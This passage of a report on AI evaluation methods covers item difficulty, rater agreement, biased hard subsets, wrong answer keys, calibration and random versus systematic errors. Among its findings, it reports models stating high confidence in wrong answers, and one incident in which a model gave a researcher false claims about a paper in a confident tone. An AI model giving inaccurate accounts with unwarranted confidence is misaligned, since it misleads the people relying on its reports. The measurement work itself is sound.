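Researchers start from a table of who got which items right and look for the values that make this table most probable. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), for example, fitted the difficulty of school problems to 1.7 million student responses and left out any problem with fewer than 50. The same calculation works with models as the test-takers. Here are two items and three models of increasing ability:

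| Ability of the model | Item A (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0) | Item B (*a* = 2.45, *b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8% |
| 1 | 62% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 92% |

For the strongest model, *a*(θ − *b*) is 0.5 × 2 = 1 on item A, so the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. On item B it is 2.45 × 1 = 2.45, which gives 92%. Item B has the higher difficulty, and the two weaker models fail it more often than item A. But the strongest model fails item A more than three times as often as item B. A designer who sorted items by *b* alone would find more of this model's errors among the easy items.

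These values are plausible. Item B has the same discrimination as a real item in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks. An item with discrimination as low as A's is also worth checking for errors, because *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that many low-discrimination items had wrong labels.

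The two-parameter formula does not account for lucky guesses. A third parameter, *c*, sets a minimum chance of a correct answer and changes the chance from P to *c* + (1 − *c*) × P. If item B were a multiple-choice question with four options and *c* were 25%, the weakest model would get it right 31% of the time instead of 8%.

The formula also assumes that one scale of difficulty suits every model. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) drops this assumption by placing models and items on a map, where a model does better on the items near it. Two models of equal ability can then have different chances of answering the same item correctly. On a set of mathematics problems in several languages, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.10 between an item's discrimination in one language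 and in another. A test designer therefore can't assume that values fitted to last year's models in English will hold for a new model in Japanese.

### Agreement among raters

Where items have no answer key, designers often sort them by how closely human raters agree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) did this for three software tests, in which people had rated code summaries, code readability, and commit messages (the notes programmers attach to a change). Six people had scored each commit message from 0 to 4. The paper classed a message as high-consensus if all six scores were the same, partial if they differed by at most one point, and low if they differed by more.

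On how well they explained the reason for a change, 21% of the messages had high consensus, 29% partial and 50% low. Across all the tests and criteria, 29% to 60% of items had partial consensus and 3% to 50% had low consensus. These ranges are wide partly because the consensus levels had to be defined differently for panels of three, six and nine members.

When a test labels items "clear" if all raters agree, the number of raters strongly affects which items get that label. On a question that splits the population 70 to 30, two raters will agree 58% of the time, three will all agree 37% of the time, and nine only 4%. A designer with two raters per item will therefore label most such questions "clear".

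He and colleagues wanted to know whether models can replace people as judges of this kind of work. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On the low-consensus commit messages, GPT-4's agreement with the six raters' median score was 0.63. Three human figures could serve as a comparison, and each suggests a different conclusion:

| Human figure | Agreement | GPT-4 at 0.63 looks |
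|---|---|---|
| One person against the median of the others, all messages | 0.78 | much worse than people |
| Raters with one another, low-consensus messages | 0.40 | much better than people |
| One person against the median of the others, low-consensus messages | 0.57 | about the same |

Only the last comparison is like for like. People also agree less on disputed messages, so the figure for all messages sets too high a standard. The figure of 0.40 sets too low a standard because a median smooths out individual quirks, which makes it easier to agree with than a single person. On the 70–30 question, one person agrees with another 58% of the time and with the majority of five others 63% of the time. A model that behaved exactly like one more rater would therefore seem five points better than people if a researcher compared its agreement with the majority to one person's agreement with another.

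Even the like-for-like comparison can mislead, because the same ratings are used to select the items and to score the people. On the most disputed code summaries in Java, the older model GPT-4-turbo beat the matched human figure by 0.43. He et al. then put a person in the model's role and selected the disputed summaries using only the other two raters' disagreement. The person came out ahead by 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo came out ahead by only 0.26 on the same summaries. Because the summaries were selected for disagreement between those two raters, anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection looks good by comparison.

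On unanimous items, the bias instead favors humans, because their agreement is perfect by definition and a model can only look worse. When only the other five raters' scores were used to group the commit messages, the remaining rater's agreement on the unanimous ones fell from 1 to 0.93 for describing the change and 0.76 for explaining it. GPT-4 was still clearly below both figures, so its shortfall on the clear items is real. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better than the older judges.

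### Difficulty built into the items

Designers can also make some items harder than others on purpose, as with Verma's wrong page numbers and LifeEval, which the next section describes. The easy and hard groups are then set before any model or person has seen the test, which rules out most of the selection problems above. If a program generates the items, the answer key is also usually correct. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* checked three logic tests made this way and had to remove 9 of 600 questions, compared with 193 of 750 from three reading tests.

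With this method, the feature the designer varies may not be what makes real cases hard. Adding digits to a sum, for example, makes it much harder for a person without paper but makes no difference to a model that can run a calculator. The test also measures only the effect of that one feature, so a user still has to find out how often it occurs in practice.

### Items that earlier models failed

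When models master a test, its makers often build a harder one from questions that models still get wrong, as with Humanity's Last Exam. Some of those questions are included only because the models happened to get them wrong by chance.

In the thousand-case example, the old version got 18 easy cases and 45 hard ones wrong. Suppose that on each attempt it has a 98% chance of getting any easy case right and a 55% chance of getting any hard one right. If a tester collects the 63 failures into a "hard set", the model's initial score on that set is zero because the set contains only cases it got wrong. When the tester asks the same questions again, the model gets nearly all of the 18 easy cases and about 25 of the 45 hard ones right, so its score rises to about 67% even though the model hasn't improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

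Requiring two failures in a row before counting a case as hard largely solves the problem. About 21 cases meet this requirement, nearly all of them hard, and the model gets about 56% of them right on the next attempt, close to its true accuracy of 55% on hard cases.

The score rises less on a retest if the model tends to repeat its errors. In Cicek and colleagues' results for GPT-5 mini, about seven in ten wrong answers came from hypotheses that the model never got right, which suggests that retesting its failures would raise the score from zero to 30% at most.

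Filtering is also unfair to the models used to do it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives the example of a filter that keeps a question if fewer than half of a panel of four models answer it correctly. Suppose model A is on the panel and exactly one of the other three models gets a question right. The question stays if A gets it wrong and is removed if A gets it right, so such questions can only count against A. A newer model that wasn't on the panel doesn't have this handicap, so part of its lead over A may come from the filter.

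Using a model to filter a test can also disadvantage other models built on the same base. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found no case in which a model rose in the ranking after another model with the same base filtered the test.

Test sets built from hard cases do not show how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests built around cases that existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

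### Wrong answer keys at both ends of the scale

A stricter filter for hard items excludes those a model missed by chance, but it also selects items with wrong answer keys, because a wrong key marks a good model's correct answer wrong every time. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test for programs that name the object in a picture. People have since relabelled all of them, so Guo could check how many original labels were wrong.

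| Photographs kept | Share of all photographs | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one common program gets wrong | about 25% | 28% |
| Those that all 66 programs get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

Very few photographs are in the last group by chance. When the programs were given eight new croppings of each photograph, they gave the original label only 0.7% of the time. But most of these photographs are not hard, since only 11% of the group had a correct label and a single labelled object that no program named. Judging by the figures, about a fifth of all the wrongly labelled photographs passed the strictest filter, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

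Filtering does not always raise the share of wrong labels. ImageNet-A, a published set of photographs that an image program got wrong, has about 10% wrong labels, no more than ImageNet itself. After the filtering, people picked out clear photographs of single objects. The program could also choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, a restriction that Guo found weakens the effect.

The programs in Guo's study are much simpler than current chatbots, but tests for chatbots have the same problem. In *MMGist* (2026), 12 models all failed the same 695 of 23,250 questions about images, and a manual check found 27.8% of those 695 defective. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised the scores of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions that had contained errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026),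 experts traced 63% of the apparent errors they audited to faults in the benchmarks.

Wrong answer keys also distort results on easy items. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, models averaged 18.8 errors on 300 simple word problems from the SVAMP test. After the researchers corrected or removed the faulty problems, the average fell to 4.3. On GSM8K, a similar test, cleaning cut the average from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the original errors were real.

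If 2% of the answer keys for the 900 easy cases in the thousand-case example are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, the same as the old version. A model that makes no mistakes can therefore get the same score as one that makes 18. If 20 of the 100 hard cases have wrong keys, a perfect model scores 80% on them. Wrong keys usually lower the hard score more than the easy one, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

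Cleaning a test can also introduce bias. The researchers who cleaned SVAMP and GSM8K inspected only the questions on which at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. If the key is wrong and every model gives the same wrong answer, nobody checks the question, and those answers still count as correct. Item response theory offers another way to find faulty questions, since a question that strong models fail more often than weak ones is probably faulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used results from 114 models on seven benchmarks to flag suspect questions, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious were faulty.

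### HealthBench's easy and hard subsets

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has several of these problems. A grader model checks each reply in a health conversation against criteria written by physicians. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes its two subsets. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and only 34 criteria, each of which more than one physician had to approve. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time scored below 32%.

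| Model | Whole test | Consensus | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 88.7 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 92.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 67.2 | 95.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.5, adjusted for length | 56.5 | 95.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, adjusted for length | 57.0 | 95.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, adjusted for length | 58.3 | 95.5 | 36.6 |

GPT-6 Astra's score on Hard, from September 2026, is not comparable with GPT-5's from a year earlier, although it is lower. OpenAI now deducts points for length because a longer reply can meet more of the criteria, and its charts for the older models mention no such deduction. A reply of 4,000 characters loses 15.7 points on Hard and 0.8 on Consensus, so at that length the deduction changes the gap between the subsets by about 15 points.

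The 59-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two subsets doesn't measure the difference between easy and hard medical questions, because Consensus limits the grading criteria while Hard limits the conversations. A reply could meet every criterion that the physicians jointly approved and still lose many points on the longer list used in Hard. Hard also consists of conversations that earlier models failed, so it has all the biases of sets chosen that way.

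The name "Consensus" can mislead as well. Physicians agreed that the 34 criteria were worth checking, but they don't always agree on whether a given reply meets them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two, had judged a reply against one of these criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But these two factors explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation was specific to the individual case, and none of the other features tested predicted it well. A test designer who treated the disputed cases as the hard ones could therefore seldom say what made them hard.

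OpenAI believes the whole test is close to a "noise ceiling" for leading models, meaning the remaining points mostly reflect measurement flaws. It gives no figure for the ceiling, so nobody can tell how many of the 63 points GPT-6 Astra misses on Hard are achievable. The company recommends a newer test for clinicians' questions, HealthBench Professional, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 64.7.

### What a test report should include

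A reader can judge a claimed gap only if the tester fixed the strata before running the models and explains how they were chosen. If models helped choose the items, the report should name those models and keep them out of the ranking. If raters helped, the report should give their agreement within each stratum, and He and colleagues also recommend publishing every individual rating. For each stratum, the report should give at least the figures below. The values shown are for the old version in the thousand-case example and use the constant 95% confidence assumed earlier.

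| | Items | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy (95% interval) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 882 | 18 | 0 | 98% (97–99%) | 95% |
| Hard | 100 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% (45–64%) | 95% |

Abstentions need their own column in the results because accuracy alone doesn't separate them from wrong answers. A model that answers all 100 hard cases and gets 55 right has the same 55% accuracy as one that declines 40 and gets 55 of the other 60 right, but the first gives 45 wrong answers and the second gives five.

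With only a hundred items, the intervals are wide. The new version's 50% on hard cases lies well inside the old version's interval, so the drop might be due to chance. Halving the interval's width requires about four times as many hard cases, which usually take the most work to write and check.

Listing the results item by item also helps and takes less work. If the new version lost five cases and gained none, chance would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time. If it lost fifteen and gained ten, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 42% of the time, and the tester would have no good reason to call the new version worse.

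## Whether models become less confident as cases get harder

A model's errors on hard cases would do much less harm if its confidence fell as fast as its accuracy. A user could then find most of the errors by checking the answers with the lowest confidence, without knowing which cases were hard. The view that high accuracy hides confident failure therefore depends on confidence staying high where accuracy drops. Psychologists studied whether this happens in people decades before anyone could test it in language models.

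### The hard-easy effect in people

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe typical results in which people were right about 60% of the time when they said they were 70% sure of an answer, and about 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. Even when they felt certain, they were wrong about one time in five, and they trusted these answers enough to bet money on them. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) found that overconfidence is largest on the hardest tests and shrinks as the tests get easier, until people are underconfident on very easy ones.

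Vanity might explain some of this, but Michael and colleagues prefer a statistical explanation that applies equally well to a machine. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only as far as the person notices it. Suppose somebody gets 75% of a test right, and their confidence moves only half as far from 75% as their accuracy does:

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
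|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 85% | −10 points |
| Medium | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Hard | 55% | 65% | +10 points |

If the three groups are the same size, this person's average confidence equals their average accuracy, but they are overconfident on every hard question. If *s* is the share of a change in accuracy that carries over to confidence, overconfidence here is (1 − *s*) × (75% − accuracy), which is zero at every level of difficulty only when *s* is 1. A general habit of overstating confidence adds the same amount to every row, so nine extra points would make the figures −1, +9 and +19.

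### Guessing an age at death

Michael and colleagues looked for the same effect in eleven models from 2024 and 2025, five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, but the results differed greatly among the six question sets. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. They were also overconfident when judging ready-made answers, about half of which were false. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions, which were easy for them.

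These sets differ in much besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which little else changes. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. A good guess is very likely to be within 20 years for a man who has already reached 80, but unlikely to be within one year for someone known only to be male. Even the best possible guesses would fall within the stated margin only 56.8% of the time on average.

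With the one-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With the 20-year margin, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. Because the life tables set the difficulty, this pattern can't come from selecting questions that the models happened to miss.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Hard-easy slope |
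|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chat) | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 |
| Average of six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.732 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.168 |

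The slope is the number of points by which overconfidence rises for each one-point rise in difficulty. Since nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, the slope is roughly 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of a change in difficulty that a model's confidence reflects. That share was about 83% for the reasoning models and about 27% for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Greater knowledge can't explain these differences, because the models in the table were almost equally accurate.

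The type of model doesn't fully explain the differences in slope either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues class as a chat model, had nearly the same slope as o3. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident on average, so its average alone would make it look cautious, but it had the steepest slope of the reasoning models.

On LifeEval, the correlation between confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Models would probably do worse on ordinary hard questions, because each LifeEval question includes a margin that shows how hard it is. Many real questions contain difficulties that the model does not notice, such as the irrelevant passages in the economics exam. On that exam, Akimitsu found that models recognized the very hardest problems as hard, but that their difficulty ratings for the other problems were barely related to their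 success.

The hard-easy effect also appears in mathematics. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models were underconfident on MATH-500, a fairly easy set, and overconfident on two harder ones. An extra stage of training reduced both problems and cut the calibration error on one of the harder sets from 23% to 12%, so developers can partly correct the effect.

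### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be useful even if it is poorly calibrated, as long as right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. This property is called discrimination. A common measure of it is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

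The old version in the thousand-case example got 882 of 900 easy cases and 55 of 100 hard ones right. Here are three ways it could state its confidence in those same answers:

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence on the whole test | AUROC | Errors in the 100 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every case | 1.3 points | 0.50 | about 6 |
| 98% on easy cases, 55% on hard ones | 0 | 0.83 | 45 |
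| 99% on easy cases, 90% on hard ones | 4.4 points | 0.83 | 45 |

A constant 95% is less overconfident on the whole test than the mixture of 99% and 90%, but it doesn't help the user find errors. The "about 6" is the number of errors a random hundred cases would contain. The mixture does help, because its lower confidence marks the hard cases.

Someone who can check only some of a large set of answers mainly needs discrimination. Someone deciding whether to act on a single answer also needs calibration on questions of that kind, because a stated 90% on a hard case would make the answer look safe when its real chance of being right is 55%. Discrimination matters more for finding hidden errors, and poor calibration is easier to fix. A user who keeps records and learns that answers stated at 90% are right 55% of the time can read 90% as 55%. This correction doesn't help when a model gives every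 answer the same number, because the user still can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

A model's confidence can fail to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of how six frontier models judge an author's age, found that five models' stated confidence either was unrelated to whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence score mainly indicated which model had produced it. However, judging a writer's age is an unusual task, and the same models may do better on others.

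### Answers buried in a folder

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on work a junior financial analyst might do. The 41 questions required linking facts from several documents. For example, to determine whether a fund could add to a position, a model had to find the fund's current value and the relevant clause of its mandate. Each model tried every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder. Each time, it had to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

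Sánchez counted between two and five linked look-ups per question. With the full folder, the models correctly answered 92% to 100% of the questions needing two look-ups and 38% to 71% of those needing five. Of the 167 wrong answers with a confidence rating, 120 (72%) were rated 80 or higher and only 15 were rated below 50.

The 72% figure depends heavily on the grading program, which rejected some right answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". The share falls to about 50% under a provisional rescoring. Neither figure proves poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model also makes confident errors. If a model stated 90% confidence in every answer and was right 90% of the time, all of its wrong answers would have a stated confidence of at least 80%.

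A better test is to compare how far confidence and accuracy fell when the documents became harder to find. Sánchez's figures allow a rough comparison for two of the models. On answers with a stated confidence, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 89% to 81% and its average confidence fell from 92% to 88%. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, and its confidence fell from 98.5% to 97.7%. Confidence therefore fell about two fifths as much as accuracy for Fable 5 and a fifth as much for GPT-5.6 Sol. These fractions are imprecise, since with 41 questions GPT-5.6 Sol's drop in accuracy could easily be chance.

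The two models also differed greatly in discrimination. The table covers answers given with the full folder.

| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60–79 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 80–89 | 26 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 90–100 | 81 | 9 | 118 | 22 |

A user who checked every answer with a stated confidence below 90 would check 37 of Fable 5's 118 answers and find 14 of its 23 errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the user would check only five answers and find four of 26 errors. Fable 5 gave more than half of its full-folder answers after its search budget had run out, which may have lowered its confidence. But when it had only the relevant documents, the budget never ran out and its confidence was still informative. It was right on 65% of answers with a stated confidence of 80 to 89 and 95% of those at 90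 or above.

Calibration varies in other recent results too. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in late 2026, the second- and third-place models were both about 46% accurate, but one had a calibration error of 20 points and the other 51. A model with that accuracy would have an error of 20 points if it stated 66% confidence in every answer, and 51 points if it stated 97%.

The errors of more than 80 points measured when the exam came out are weaker evidence, because any model looks overconfident on a set of questions it got wrong.

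Some models are underconfident instead. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found this for Claude Opus 4.6 on all four of their question types. Other models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis reports that on AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it does not get right. A low rate shows that a model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't only if it also gets many questions right, because a model could reach 0% by declining everything. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

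### A hundred open conjectures

Open problems in mathematics are an extreme kind of hard case. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved spaces with the tools of calculus. The model had to choose conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and state a probability for each. The researchers later excluded eight that had already been solved and five whose statements were faulty.

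On the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10.3%), all with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

As estimates of the success rate, these probabilities were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25 instead of 0.351 (lower is better). They were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or above and five of the other 70, so the ratings would have helped a mathematician with time for only 17 attempts choose which problems to try.

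With only nine successes, it is uncertain how well the ranking would work on other problems. A standard 95% interval for the AUROC runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. Five of the nine successes came from two arguments, one that solved two related problems and one that solved three, so the nine provide less evidence than nine independent successes would.

The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance, but the choice of problems probably added to it. The model picked the conjectures it rated most solvable, so the list will contain many whose chances it overestimated. It might have correctly given most other conjectures a low probability. The study also covers only predictions made before an attempt, which can differ from a model's confidence in a finished proof.

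### Numbers and tone

Most users never see a confidence percentage and have to judge from the tone of the prose how sure the model is. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. From best to worst calibrated, they were the model's internal probability for each option, which users of commercial chatbots often can't see; how often the model repeated the same answer; the wording of its hedges; and the confidence number it stated when asked.

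Whether stated confidence or internal probability is better calibrated may depend on how the model answers. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was slightly better calibrated. Their models reasoned before answering, and a model that has just written that the answer should be C will give C a high internal probability, even if the reasoning was poor.

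Hedges are also vague. When Terranova and colleagues asked English speakers how much confidence hedged answers conveyed, the average range was 23 points wide. Japanese speakers read expressions of high certainty as weaker than speakers of the other six languages did.

Models may also rank phrases like "almost certain" and "I think" differently than a reader expects. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that, on a set of science questions, the average probability for GPT-4o's "almost certain" is 68%, slightly below the 71% for "I think".

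A model's tone could be least informative on hard questions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the wording of 29 models with their internal probabilities. In 20 of them, the two tended to match better on easier tasks, but the average trend across all 29 could be due to chance. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models favored decisive wording and hedged little.

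While Sánchez was preparing the paper with Fable 5's help, the model's replies combined accurate tables from the experiment with three false claims about the paper and its design. The tone gave no obvious sign of which parts were false. This was one incident, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

A model's behavior can show that a problem is hard when its numerical confidence and tone don't make that clear. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that failed them. On harder problems, a model's solutions were longer and its answers changed more often when the problem was reworded. Both signals correlated with difficulty at about 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the model's uncertainty about each successive word. The two stronger signals still indicated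 difficulty among problems the model got right.

These signals still miss some errors on easy problems. One problem gave √(*x* + 2) = 2 and asked for (*x* + 2)², which is 16. The small open model Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option for the original wording but the right one for all seven rewordings. The measure compares the rewordings only with one another, so it rated the model perfectly consistent and did not flag the original answer.

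### A result that would settle the point

OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the models that Sánchez tested, and those models differed enough that it is risky to guess how their successors behave. A decisive test would give current models several hundred hard questions and a matching set of easy ones. The designers would check the answer keys, decide in advance which questions count as hard without basing that on which ones models get wrong, and avoid wording that reveals a question's difficulty. About 400 hard questions would be enough to measure accuracy on hard questions to within five percentage points.

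Suppose accuracy fell from 98% on the easy set to 55% on the hard one. The claim that models fail confidently on hard cases would be right for those models if their average confidence fell by only ten points, but wrong if it fell by about 40.

The testers should also report discrimination within the hard set, meaning how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that states 55% confidence on every hard case and gets 55% of them right is well calibrated there, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. The testers should then collect ordinary prose answers to the same questions and ask readers how sure each one sounds. If the stated numbers fell on hard cases but the readers' estimates didn't, only users who ask for a number would be warned.

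## Whether errors on hard cases are systematic or random

A user who doubts an answer can ask again or put the question to another company's model. Either check can expose a random error, but only asking another model can expose a systematic one, and only if that model doesn't make the same mistake. The danger of errors on hard cases therefore depends partly on whether they are random or systematic, and on how often different models make the same ones.

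### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, meaning one model's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. If each model has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35.2% of the time (6.4% + 28.8%), which is less often than a single model. The same arithmetic applies to three independent attempts by one model.

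| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of three right | Majority of fifteen right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 21.3% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts makes the more likely answer even more likely to be chosen. In the thousand-case example, if the old version's attempts are independent, taking the majority of three reduces errors on easy cases from 18 to about one, but errors on hard cases only from 45 to about 43. Overall accuracy rises from 93.7% to 95.6%, and nearly all the remaining errors are on hard cases.

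Voting can work much better when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a model is right on 40% of its attempts at a problem. If the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, fifty attempts will produce about 20 right answers and 30 identical wrong ones, and the vote will pick the wrong answer. If the wrong attempts are spread evenly over six different answers, each of those gets only about five votes and the right answer wins easily. The result of a vote on hard problems therefore depends on both how often the model is wrong and whether its wrong answers coincide.

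### Bias and variance in one model's answers

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random. They used a standard statistical decomposition:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model answers the same yes-or-no question many times, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Its bias is the distance between its average score and 1, and its variance measures how widely the scores spread around that average. A model that is right seven times out of ten has an average of 0.7, so its bias² is 0.3² = 0.09 and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which add up to its error rate of 0.30. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by error the "error-incoherence", which here is 0.21/0.30, or 70%. For a model that is wrong every time, it is zero.

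For a group of questions, incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error, so models with the same accuracy can have different scores. A model that always gets the same eight out of ten questions right and the other two wrong has an incoherence of zero, while a model with an 80% chance of getting each question right has an incoherence of 80%. The study's main results use a version of this measure designed for models that state a probability for each option, but the squared-error version gave similar results.

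The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software, and answered questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting where they could measure it, the random share of the error was larger on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Models also tended to be less accurate on those questions, so the results suggest that errors are more random on hard cases than on easy ones.

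To test whether difficulty alone explained the pattern, the researchers split the answers to each question at that question's median amount of reasoning. Answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as those with less, but their errors were considerably more random. Telling a model to reason for longer had a different and much smaller effect, slightly reducing the random share of errors for every model except Sonnet 4.

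Model size had no consistent effect on the share of errors that were random. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer random and systematic errors. Their random share was lower than that of smaller models on easy questions, but about the same or slightly higher on the hardest ones.

The study also tested whether averaging repeated answers reduces error, using 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, averaged in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, but bias did not change.

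However, voting may not help even when a large share of the error is random. A model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly three times out of ten has an error of 0.70 and a variance of 0.21, so 30% of its error counts as random. Averaging many attempts removes that 30%, but the resulting answer is consistently wrong.

### Objections to the study

Much of the criticism concerned the word "incoherence" and what the researchers inferred from it. They had presented the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics replied that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It describes the make-up of the errors, not how many there are, so a broken program that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, and an excellent model counts as highly incoherent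 if its variance is tiny but its bias is even smaller.

Critics also accused the paper of selective emphasis, because in most of its experiments the errors of larger models were no more random than those of smaller ones. One of the researchers replied that the balance depends on how the experiments are weighted, since two of the three kinds pointed the other way. But one of those two was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals and organizations by intelligence and coherence, and the other trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure. Neither is strong evidence about exam questions, where the effect of model size was mixed.

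Comparing long and short attempts at the same question can't rule out that the answers from longer attempts vary more because of the question, whatever the model. On many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them.

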